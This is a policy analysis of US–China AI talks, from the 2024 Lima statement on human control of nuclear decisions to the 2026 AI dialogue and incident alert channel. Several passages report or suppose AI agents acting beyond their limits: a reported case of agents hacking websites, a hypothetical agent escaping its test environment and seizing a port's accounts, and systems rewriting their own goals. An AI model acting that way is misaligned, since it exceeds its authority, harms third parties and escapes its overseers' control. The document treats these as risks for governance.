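The nontechnical subjects that RAND preferred, such as risk management frameworks, leave out much of what would help engineers make a model safer. Singer went further than RAND and wanted the two governments to compare how they organize "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave, while keeping secret any specialized knowledge of biology and the prompts that extract sensitive data.

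RAND also thought the United States could learn from China, particularly about incident reporting. All three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it, while American policymakers were still debating how it should work. The CAC, which had issued the generative AI rules with six other agencies, sent representatives to Geneva. The Americans could have asked them how the reporting worked without revealing anything about their own models.

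## What did the November 2024 statement on nuclear decisions settle, and what did it leave open?

On 16 November 2024 in Lima, six months after the Geneva talks, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never said so before, according to The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Neither government defined human control, proposed a way to verify it or limited AI in the systems that would warn a leader of an attack. Two months later, both speakers in a CSIS debate accepted the principle but disagreed about how much AI should shape what a president sees before deciding.

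### The wording in Washington and Beijing

The two governments published separate accounts of the meeting instead of a joint document. The White House (2024) wrote that Biden and Xi affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The main Chinese account, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), words this statement the same way except that the two presidents "stressed" the need. About three and a half hours later, the ministry's spokesperson published a second account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

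| Point | White House | Main Chinese account | Chinese spokesperson's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | "Affirmed" | "Stressed" | "Affirmed" |
| Need to address AI risks and make AI safer | Included | Missing | Included |
| Caution in developing military AI | Included | Missing | Included |

Beijing therefore accepted all three American points, but its main account leaves out Xi's agreement to be careful with military AI.

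Translation causes less trouble here than it does with *anquan*. In the Chinese report by Han and Yang, journalists at the state news agency Xinhua, the clause is 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定, roughly "should maintain human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons". Like the English, it is plainly worded but doesn't specify what control requires. Neither government's sentence mentions AI, so readers have to infer the connection from the surrounding sentences. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), a short English item, made the connection explicit by adding "instead of AI".

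Xi attacked American export controls at the same meeting. The main Chinese account includes his phrase for them, "small yard, high fences", and a complaint about countries that overstretch national security. Neither government connected the nuclear sentence to that dispute. As far as the public record shows, China accepted the principle without getting anything on chips.

### From the 2022 commitment to Lima

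The United States had already promised, in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy, to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States made a similar promise in a UN paper that year. Shanahan (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the UN paper doesn't mention AI either.

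The United States then tried to get other governments to make the same promise. It included it in a political declaration on military AI in February 2023 but had removed it by November. Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, explained that the line might have become a "stumbling block" for governments otherwise ready to endorse the declaration. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, which quotes her, notes that nobody has said which governments objected.

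Before the Woodside summit, newspapers predicted that Biden and Xi would pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command, but Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment said in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) that the two sides "may not be there yet". The presidents made no such pledge and set up no formal talks on the subject. Biden's aides said only that Sullivan would keep discussing it with Wang Yi.

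Lawfare suggests several reasons. The two governments had hardly ever talked about military AI. The United States had also already made the promise on its own, so repeating it would concede nothing, which may have made the offer less attractive to Beijing. And people tend to think less of a proposal because a rival made it, a bias psychologists call reactive devaluation. The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) also says the American commitment made the idea unattractive to China as a negotiating point.

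This explanation works only if Beijing saw the promise as something to bargain over. A government that mainly feared an accidental war would have welcomed the other side's existing commitment and could have joined it without giving anything up.

In June 2024 Tarun Chhabra, who had led the American delegation in Geneva, told a conference in Washington that China did not agree with the American position, according to a paraphrase in The Washington Times (2024). In the newspaper's direct quotations, he said that autonomous systems shouldn't get near a decision to launch and that all countries should "sign up to that". Beijing's refusal to endorse American wording doesn't show that it wanted machines to launch missiles. Kurt Campbell, the deputy secretary of state, said at the same conference that China resisted any talks that might limit the growth of its arsenal but might be willing to discuss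 AI.

Five months later Xi accepted the principle, and neither government has explained what changed. The narrower wording may have helped, since the American promise of 2022 covers actions that *inform* a nuclear decision, while the Lima statement covers only the decision itself. Beijing could accept it without promising anything about the sensors and software used to warn its leaders of an attack. There may also have been more official contact than the public saw, since ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* mentions a working group on nuclear command and control in 2024.

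### The Brookings–Tsinghua contribution

Participants in the unofficial Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue believe their talks prepared the way for the statement. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua center, said the talks grew out of a session on AI at a Tsinghua forum in July 2019, after which Brookings proposed a regular US–China dialogue. Chris Meserole, who helped start it for Brookings, said the founders had nuclear nonproliferation in mind as a precedent because its rules began between two powers and then spread to others. Both spoke at a January 2025 webinar, Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). The group had met 11 times by then and 14 times by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

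Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported that by the spring of 2024 the two teams had agreed that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons and be responsible for it. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* had also recommended the idea to the governments as an early win. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief who leads the American team, told the webinar that he was proud the presidents had "endorsed this principle". Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits the dialogue with laying the groundwork for the presidents' decision.

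The dates support a smaller claim, that the experts had the principle ready before the presidents adopted it and had shown that well-connected Chinese scholars could accept it. But Chhabra reported Beijing's refusal after the teams had reached their understanding, so that understanding alone can't have persuaded the Chinese government. The webinar speakers were also describing their own project, at an event where its funder was thanked.

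The teams also tried to settle what the words mean. Their glossary of AI terms, published in August 2024, started with six entries, including "autonomy and automation" and "human-machine interaction", but not "human control". It sets out each government's published definitions for comparison and does not offer common ones. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) argues that the Chinese side has begun to spell out what "meaningful human control" requires, while the Americans do not use the term. That is too strong a claim about American writers in general, since *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), in the Texas National Security Review, makes meaningful human control the first of its five principles. But it is a fair warning about official language, because the US government promises a "human in the loop", and a person can be in the loop without understanding what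 the system is doing.

### Legal force, verification and the missing subjects

The statement has no legal force, so a later president could drop it without breaking any law. Mennesson and Harjani (2025), in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, call it a political declaration, and MacCarthy and Schonander write that it "did not amount to a formal agreement".

The statement also applies to only two countries. The Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear* calls for every nuclear state to join and predicts that a more formal agreement would need a definition of autonomy. Verification would be hard however many countries joined. Inspectors can count missiles in satellite images, but they can't see from outside whether a person or a program approves a launch order, and no government will let a rival examine its command network.

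In Lima, Biden and Xi promised human control only over the use of nuclear weapons. That leaves out warning systems, and it would also allow an AI to order a conventional missile strike on a nuclear base. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, most of John F. Kennedy's advisers recommended conventional air strikes on the Soviet missile sites in Cuba, which could easily have led to nuclear war. Brookings concludes from this that a ban on AI starting a nuclear war should also cover conventional strikes on nuclear weapons.

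### NC3 and the always/never requirement

Shanahan, a US lieutenant general, lists five functions of nuclear command in American doctrine: force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. Situation monitoring includes watching for an attack, and force direction means carrying out the order. NC3 is the equipment, procedures and people that make these functions possible. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and many ordinary military networks feed information into them. The Lima sentence concerns decision-making but does not mention monitoring or planning, which determine what the leader knows and which options are ready when it is time to decide.

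NC3 has to meet two conflicting demands, which specialists call "always/never". The weapons must always be available when the president orders their use, and it must never be possible to use them by accident or without that order. Giving a launch system more ways to receive an order makes it more dependable, but every extra path is another place where a false order could get in. A strict lock prevents unauthorized use but might also stop a genuine order after an attack has destroyed half the communications.

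A system that is right 99 percent of the time would be excellent for sorting photographs and far below this standard.

### The CSIS debate on AI in NC3

On 24 January 2025 the Project on Nuclear Issues at CSIS held a debate on whether the United States should rely more on AI "to enhance decision-making in its NC3 systems". Heather Williams opened it by recalling the Biden–Xi statement and a talk two days later in which General Anthony Cotton, head of US Strategic Command, described using AI to make nuclear operations more efficient.

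Sarah Mineiro, a nonresident associate at CSIS who had worked at the Pentagon, spoke for the motion, though she admitted she was probably exaggerating her view a little for the debate. She would allow AI almost everywhere in NC3, except to release nuclear weapons automatically with no human on the loop. Her best argument was that the president would have longer to think if software could sort the sensor data, identify the objects and calculate their paths faster than people can. An intercontinental missile generally leaves about 25 to 30 minutes for a response. She added that missile warning already uses AI to analyze data, and that the government's nuclear weapons agency has invested heavily in supercomputers to model the effects of the weapons. In her rebuttal, she also opposed using generative AI to help draft the American response to an attack.

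Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) argued that a human in the loop may have control in name only. In 2003, American Patriot air defense systems shot down two friendly aircraft while their operators were officially in control. Scharre said the machine was actually in control. The operators didn't understand the automation, and it failed in conditions it had not encountered before.

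Scharre's second argument was that AI fails on situations missing from its training data, and there is no data from a nuclear war. A system could work well through years of peace, earn its operators' trust and then fail in the first real crisis. He contrasted this with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who received an alert of five incoming American missiles in 1983. Petrov found it odd that a surprise attack would use only five, and he knew that the satellite warning system was new and might not work properly. He correctly told his superiors that it was malfunctioning. Scharre expected an AI to do whatever its training had taught it.

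Scharre had listed many human errors, including six nuclear missiles that the Air Force left unattended for 36 hours in 2007 and unknowingly flew across the country. Chris Andrews of the National Defense University, who was there to question both speakers, thought this record might be a reason for more automated help. Scharre accepted simple automated checks but said the comparison with self-driving cars doesn't work for nuclear weapons, because the cars improve by having accidents on real roads.

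By the end, the two agreed more than the motion suggests. Both would let AI design chips but not launch weapons. Scharre also thought image recognition was a sensible way to spot mobile missile launchers, but he called using AI to predict a surprise attack "a terrible application".

Mineiro and Scharre still disagreed about warning data. A missile's path obeys the same physics in war as in peace, so software trained on thousands of test flights should recognize a wartime launch, which supports Mineiro. But an enemy at war will try to fool the sensors, and the meaning of five missiles depends on context that flight paths don't show. These points support Scharre, and they matter more because a false alarm during a crisis could start a war.

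A short exchange with Williams weakened Mineiro's position more than Scharre's speeches did. Mineiro had said that responsibility is clear because an accountable person always makes the decision. Williams asked whether investigators could always trace who was responsible if AI had supplied some of the information and something went wrong. Mineiro answered, "No. You would not."

### What the debate and the two centers said about China

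China was mentioned several times, mostly as a rival whose reaction mattered. Andrews mentioned the Biden–Xi statement and asked how adversaries would respond if they saw the United States relying more on AI. Mineiro replied that Russia and China had invested heavily in AI, had different thresholds for using strategic weapons and would interpret American decision-making based on their own assumptions. She didn't say how the statement might affect this.

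A USA Today journalist asked whether China's expected move toward launch on warning, which means firing before incoming missiles land, made AI in NC3 more dangerous for both countries. Launch on warning would leave Chinese leaders very little time to notice a false alarm. Mineiro disputed the premise because the uses of AI she had in mind come well before a launch and the risk exists anyway. Scharre said that China's growing arsenal, Russian threats and new technologies together raised the stakes.

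Only Scharre assessed the statement itself. He called China's agreement "a huge diplomatic win" and said the next step was to work out what it means in practice, including internal guidance on how AI may and may not be used. Williams said people should watch what happened to the statement, and suggested that Trump and Vladimir Putin could discuss a human-in-the-loop statement if they resumed arms control talks. Russia had historically been reluctant to sign one. Nobody proposed offering China anything in exchange for a clearer promise, or withholding talks until it made one.

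CSIS and CSET seem to have published very little about the statement, and apparently no article or paper devoted to it. The strongest praise in the CSIS transcript came from a guest from another think tank. CSET's most relevant work came before Lima. The Lima statement is the sort of small step that CSET's Bresnick had recommended after Woodside, but it does not address the Chinese worries about early warning that he later documented.

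### A human decision based on a filtered warning

Suppose a nuclear power's satellites detect 400 flashes of heat during a tense week. Nearly all are rocket tests, fires or reflections. There are too many to study in time, so software discards 395 and sends five to the duty officer as probable missiles, with 97 percent confidence.

The missiles would land 28 minutes after the first flash. By minute 8 the officer has checked that the software is running normally and has alerted the command center. By minute 12 the head of state is on the line. A launch order takes ten minutes to carry out, so the decision has to come by minute 18. The head of state spends six minutes asking questions and then orders a launch.

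The five flashes were sunlight on clouds. A radar station had detected nothing, but the software had learned that this station often misses launches, so it gave the station's report little weight, and the head of state never heard about it.

This country has honored the Lima statement, because a person received the warning, thought about it and decided. The 2022 American commitment to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing nuclear decisions might have covered the problem, since the filtering was clearly critical to informing this one. But the government could reply that the duty officer was a human in the loop.

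Mineiro could point out that the head of state had time to ask questions only because of the software. If analysts had sorted the flashes by hand and taken six minutes longer, there would have been no time left. Scharre could answer that the extra minutes were wasted because the software had already removed the one fact that would have made someone doubt the warning.

### Saltini and Pan's numerical limit

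Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, published three weeks after the Lima meeting, fear that promises of human control give "little more than an illusion of safety". They would like the United States and China to agree that AI must not increase the risk of nuclear war, and then to set a maximum probability of accidental launch, for example 1 in 10 million per year. They base this on the regulation of nuclear power plants. American regulators decided in 1986 that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation, and they leave engineers some freedom in how to meet such goals.

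Analysts estimate the risk with an event tree, which multiplies the yearly chance of an initial failure by the chance that each safeguard also fails. Suppose the software in the example above raises such a false alarm once in ten years. Radar fails to correct 1 in 100 of these, operators who check the original data miss 1 in 50 of those that radar doesn't correct, and the head of state orders a launch in 1 of every 100 that the operators miss. The yearly risk from this one kind of false alarm is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.01, or 1 in 5 million, which is already double the limit.

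If the operators have grown used to trusting the software and miss 1 in 5, the risk rises to 1 in 500,000. The Lima sentence applies equally to both cases because a human makes the final decision in each, even though the second is ten times more dangerous.

Nobody knows these numbers. There is no way to measure how often a leader would order a launch on a false alarm, and the calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently, which is doubtful if the same software processes both the satellite and the radar data. Saltini and Pan accept that the attempt may fail but think it would still be worthwhile, because it would expose how little the promise of human control guarantees. They are less convincing on verification. They object that rules such as "keep a human in the loop" are hard to verify, but Washington would find it no easier to check a probability that the PLA had calculated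 for its own secret network.

### Shanahan on AI outside the nuclear system

Shanahan welcomes the statement as an important beginning but worries that it draws attention away from a less obvious danger, that AI will give leaders false confidence in the information they receive. The information may come from systems that nobody regards as nuclear. For instance, an intelligence analyst might use a language model to summarize troop movements, the summary might go into a wider assessment, and nuclear planners might rely on that assessment without knowing that a model helped write it. He wants American leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to assessments that support nuclear options.

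He found no evidence that any nuclear state, including the United States, intends to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. Eight months earlier, Mineiro had told the CSIS audience that AI was already in use across almost all of NC3. Much of this contradiction probably comes from different definitions of AI. Mineiro counted signal processing and the design of computer chips, and acknowledged that people define AI in many ways. A government could define AI narrowly enough to claim that it had none in its warning system.

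In Shanahan's most serious scenario, AI could reliably find submarines and mobile missile launchers. A country might then fear losing the weapons it needs to strike back and be tempted to use them early in a crisis. Chinese military writers have worried that AI could weaken their country's nuclear forces in this way, according to The Washington Times. Scharre, the skeptic in the CSIS debate, considered identifying mobile launchers a sensible use of AI. But even a reliable application can frighten the other side into a dangerous posture, and human control over the final launch decision doesn't remove that fear.

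### Sullivan's defense of the statement

In an article republished by Asialink in January 2026, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser when the statement was made, answered the complaint that it was too easy. He admitted that it might look like low-hanging fruit, since hardly anyone wants AI to control nuclear weapons, but wrote that "there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit" with the Chinese government on security. Beijing distrusts American proposals to reduce risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in international bodies, so China had to be willing to differ from Russia in public. The statement took more than a year to negotiate.

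Sullivan has an interest in defending his own work, but other evidence shows that the agreement was hard to reach. The United States failed to reach it at Woodside and, by Chhabra's account, again in Geneva. It had dropped similar language from its own declaration to avoid losing signatories, and Williams independently described Russia's reluctance.

He claims more broadly that the statement proved the two countries can manage AI risk while they compete. On the day of the meeting he had called it a first step, and Digital Watch's *Biden and Xi reach agreement to restrict AI in nuclear weapons decisions* cited a Reuters report that it was unclear whether more talks or concrete action would follow. General Cotton told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would remain subordinate to humans and that his command would use it to speed up decisions, both of which are compatible with the Lima statement.

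In October 2025, Mennesson and Harjani looked for further steps and found that neither government's latest AI policies mentioned AI in nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3). They couldn't tell whether the governments had neglected the subject or were keeping quiet to protect a military advantage.

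## How have CSIS and CSET responded to the AI dialogue that Trump and Xi began in 2026?

CSIS takes no institutional position on the dialogue, and its analysts first discussed it as one item in a summit dominated by trade, Taiwan and technological rivalry. CSET's analysts had argued years earlier for some of what the two governments announced in 2026, including a direct channel for warnings. The governments have left open most of the details that would determine whether the channel works, and in early December it was still unclear whether they had held their second round of talks.

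### The Beijing summit and the first commentary

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in mid-May to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Julian Gewirtz, a former Biden official, traced the American interest to Anthropic's briefing on Claude Mythos, though he was speaking from outside the Trump administration.

CSIS responded on 15 May, while Trump was still flying home. Henrietta Levin, a senior fellow with the Freeman Chair, recorded what she called the first emergency episode of the podcast Pekingology with Jonathan Czin, a former China director at the White House. CSIS's *Trump and Xi Meet in China* lists their subjects as Taiwan, technology, trade, the war in Iran and soybeans, among others. Czin works at Brookings, so his views in the episode are those of a Brookings scholar.

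At the same hour, Edgard Kagan, Scott Kennedy and Bonny Lin assessed the summit in a live event. CSIS's announcement of the event, *What did the Trump-Xi Summit Achieve?* (2026), listed trade, investment, Iran and Taiwan as the expected topics, but not AI. CSIS's *Trump-Xi 2026 Summit* (2026) collects written analysis, including Levin's "America Has Lost Its Leverage Over China", published two days before the summit ended, and a 20 May piece by Lauryn Williams and Kuhu Badgi on what the summit did and did not reveal about technology competition.

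Programs and titles show what the organizers thought an audience would want to hear about, so they are poor evidence of what each analyst thinks about talks on loss of control. The Chinese foreign ministry did not confirm the AI dialogue until 19 May, so anyone speaking on 15 May had little to assess beyond an agreement to talk. But if Levin's title is right, threatening to withhold the AI talks would give Washington little leverage.

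The AI Policy Podcast was between hosts during the summit, but in August Aalok Mehta and CSET's Helen Toner used it to discuss AI agents that escape containment. By November that danger was a standard argument for the dialogue. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an Agence France-Presse explainer in The Straits Times, listed out-of-control agents among the shared risks, along with attacks on infrastructure and help with building bioweapons. OpenAI had already acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal.

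Former officials gave Washington a more self-interested reason for taking part, arguing in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) that the talks would offer insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. CSET's Sam Bresnick had made a milder version of this point about Geneva, saying that such meetings could help American officials understand how China defines and reduces AI risks. Chinese officials who read the former officials' argument would have reason to say less, because learning where a rival is vulnerable helps only one side, whereas learning how it defines a risk helps both avoid misunderstanding.

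### What the governments announced in September

In Manhattan on 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Vice-Premier He Lifeng that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal kept chip export controls out of the discussion and that Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept. Experts interviewed by Lim and Kok (2026) for *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* saw room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management, although American accusations of AI theft had deepened mistrust.

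Beijing accepted within days. Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, and at the end each government published its own account of the result. The news report *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts.

| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
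| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warning channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" as its preferred term for AI in general, so an "SI incident" could involve an ordinary chatbot. The White House announced that the two leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Chinese officials kept writing "AI" in their own text, which suggests that they did not feel bound to use it.

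Neither text mentions loss of control, weapons or testing. The phrase "risks and benefits" is broad enough that Beijing can raise access to technology under "benefits" and Washington can raise misuse under "risks", as the two sides did in Geneva.

### Bessent and He as leaders of the talks

The two governments assigned the dialogue to their lead trade negotiators. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, names He and Bessent as the heads of the two delegations and treats their September meeting as the first round. It also reports that the two sides were preparing the next round within the trade mechanism. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) placed the AI discussion within "consultations on economic and trade issues".

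The American proposal kept chips off the AI agenda, but the same two men handled chips, tariffs and AI. MacCarthy and Schonander had asked in their Brookings commentary for chips to be kept out of the AI talks, and the Biden administration had insisted on this in Geneva. That separation is harder to maintain when the same people handle both subjects. If Washington tightens its chip rules a week before an AI meeting, He is unlikely to forget the new rules just because they aren't on the agenda.

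The case for the arrangement is that Bessent and He have direct access to their presidents and already meet regularly, so the talks don't need to be scheduled separately. The officials in Geneva were much more junior. Critics of Geneva, however, thought the delegations lacked technical depth. A finance minister and a vice-premier won't provide that themselves, so it will depend on whom they bring. The public statements from September don't mention any laboratory experts, regulators or military officers.

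### What the incident channel would have to do

The incident channel is the closest the two governments have come to the crisis mechanism that Ryan Fedasiuk proposed in 2022, when he was at CSET, although he was worried mainly about military systems that misread an attack. Bessent has described the channel as a way to warn of serious incidents involving either side's models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). That description might not cover military systems such as a ship's automatic defenses. EconoTimes added that the public statements do not identify who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

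The Agence France-Presse explainer quotes two people on why such details matter. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche called a hotline a step in the right direction and asked how either government would assure the other that an AI agent inside its infrastructure was not part of a deliberate attack. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, asked whether the text defines an incident, and whether a stolen model or a market crash would count.

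Suppose an American laboratory is testing an agent, and the agent gets out of its test environment. By the next morning it has logged into the scheduling computers of a Chinese port. The laboratory tells Washington, and an official uses the channel to warn Beijing. A bare message that "an American system may be on your network" would be nearly useless, because the Chinese engineers would still have to find the agent. A useful message would list the addresses the agent is working from and the accounts it has taken over, so that the port can lock it out.

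But an American intelligence agency that had deliberately broken into the port could send the same message as a cover story. Beijing would be more likely to believe the warning if it came before the port found the intruder, its details proved accurate, and the activity stopped when Washington promised it would. The laboratory and the Pentagon might prefer to keep those details secret because they would reveal something about what the agent can do. An official who has to get their approval on a Sunday may send the warning too late for Beijing to believe it.

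Definitions are likely to cause a different problem. China's generative AI rules list incitement to subvert state power as a safety failure, alongside discrimination and false medical advice. If Chinese officials applied that list in the channel, they could report an American chatbot's answers about Taiwan as an incident, and Washington would almost certainly refuse to treat it as one. The governments can avoid the problem by limiting the channel to physical harm, intrusions and systems that nobody can shut down, a narrower scope than either has published so far.

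### Shenzhen and human control of military AI

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said in a speech in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Keeping people in command is close to what safety researchers mean by preventing loss of control, so the American agenda in effect included that subject. But RAND had classed technical exchanges on testing among the riskier kinds of cooperation.

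Trump told the APEC leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, and that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi called on the two countries to address AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A bilateral dialogue can accommodate both positions, since Trump objected to global regulation and Xi asked for coordination between two governments.

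The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He worded this differently in the same interview, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Both quotations are in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

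Bessent's first version would require both navies to change how they use some shipboard defense systems that, as Fedasiuk had noted, can fire without a human decision. The second probably wouldn't, because shooting down an incoming missile is not a major operation. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report on the understanding, raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike.

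Beijing has not confirmed either version. According to the Czech report, the Chinese foreign ministry wrote that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, but did not mention limits on military systems. After the Lima meeting, the main Chinese account did include the sentence on nuclear weapons, almost word for word. If Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding correctly, it is much broader than the Lima statement, but there is much less evidence for it. That description also came from a finance minister speaking about armed forces, and the public accounts do not name any participant from the PLA.

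### Did the November exchange take place?

UDN reported that both sides had formally confirmed 27 November for the next round. Their teams had met in person and online to settle the agenda and participants. The caption to a 24 November op-ed in Caixin, a Chinese business outlet, still gave only the month.

The status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear in early December, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which relayed a South China Morning Post report. Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the subject in Shenzhen. The governments may have met quietly on the 27th or postponed the session. Both had publicized the September talks almost at once, so a round with no clear public result would be a change from that practice.

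Toner said the real test of the Geneva talks would be whether they continued. By that test, the 2026 dialogue has already done slightly better, because the presidents returned to the subject at two further summits and scheduled a second round within about two months. Whether it has done much better depends on a meeting that neither government had clearly accounted for. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December, which gave both sides a reason to have results to present.

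### Chips and the limits of the dialogue

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had estimated that such rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 percent. The new rules therefore threatened computing power that China could not easily replace.

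China's Commerce Ministry said the rules violated the two leaders' understandings and warned of countermeasures. It then extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals that American manufacturers need, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said Beijing was "having some patience" while Washington decided what it wanted. AI chips and export controls remained unresolved after Shenzhen, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

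This was an early test of MacCarthy and Schonander's recommendation to keep chip rules separate from AI safety talks, and at first the separation held. Washington tightened its chip rules without asking for anything on AI safety in return, and Xi still talked about AI risk three days later. The separation would look less successful if Beijing let the November session lapse because of the chip rules, but public accounts don't connect the two.

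None of this resembles the chips-for-safety exchange. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought Trump's confidence that the United States was ahead gave him more freedom to approve talks, but he called "a grand bargain, or some kind of arms control treaty for AI" very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The exchange of worries about loss of control that the Center for American Progress wanted in September requires less agreement than a treaty and requires neither side to make a concession in return.

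In the Caixin op-ed *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This is a more demanding subject than comparing methods of testing before release, which Bessent wanted to do. The United States would find developers' obligations harder to discuss, since Trump had spoken in September against adding new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

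### Chinese scholars on narrow cooperation

Chinese experts have supported the talks while rejecting the idea that AI development should slow down. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), a mid-September report in the Party-owned Global Times, quoted experts who argued that even the winner of a race could not escape AI's risks. They wanted Washington to stop treating China's progress as a threat. China has an obvious interest in that conclusion because its companies lack the best chips, but that doesn't make the experts' point about shared risk false.

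The more detailed case came from a forum at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, described in The Free Press Journal. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had said that their companies had slowed internal development, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had proposed a legal limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human help. Gao Wen, who co-wrote the 2021 paper warning that AI improving itself far beyond human intelligence could end in catastrophe, replied that "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals, a narrow exception that still covers the central case of loss of control.

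Gong Ke, who directs a state-linked institute on AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, rather than powerful people with their own interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation, and called for mandatory incident reporting. As a practical first step for the US–China channel, he proposed that the two sides align their definitions of an AI accident and decide which incidents each must report. Gao added that cooperation would speed up AI progress and that conflict would hurt both countries.

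This kind of cooperation gives each side early warning of the other's failures without requiring either to slow its laboratories, open them to inspectors or change its chip policy. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the session, pointed to its main weakness when he cautioned that the companies building the leading models may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. If he is right, restrictions on systems that have already gone beyond their design would often come late, and a reporting channel would alert the other government after an escape had begun.
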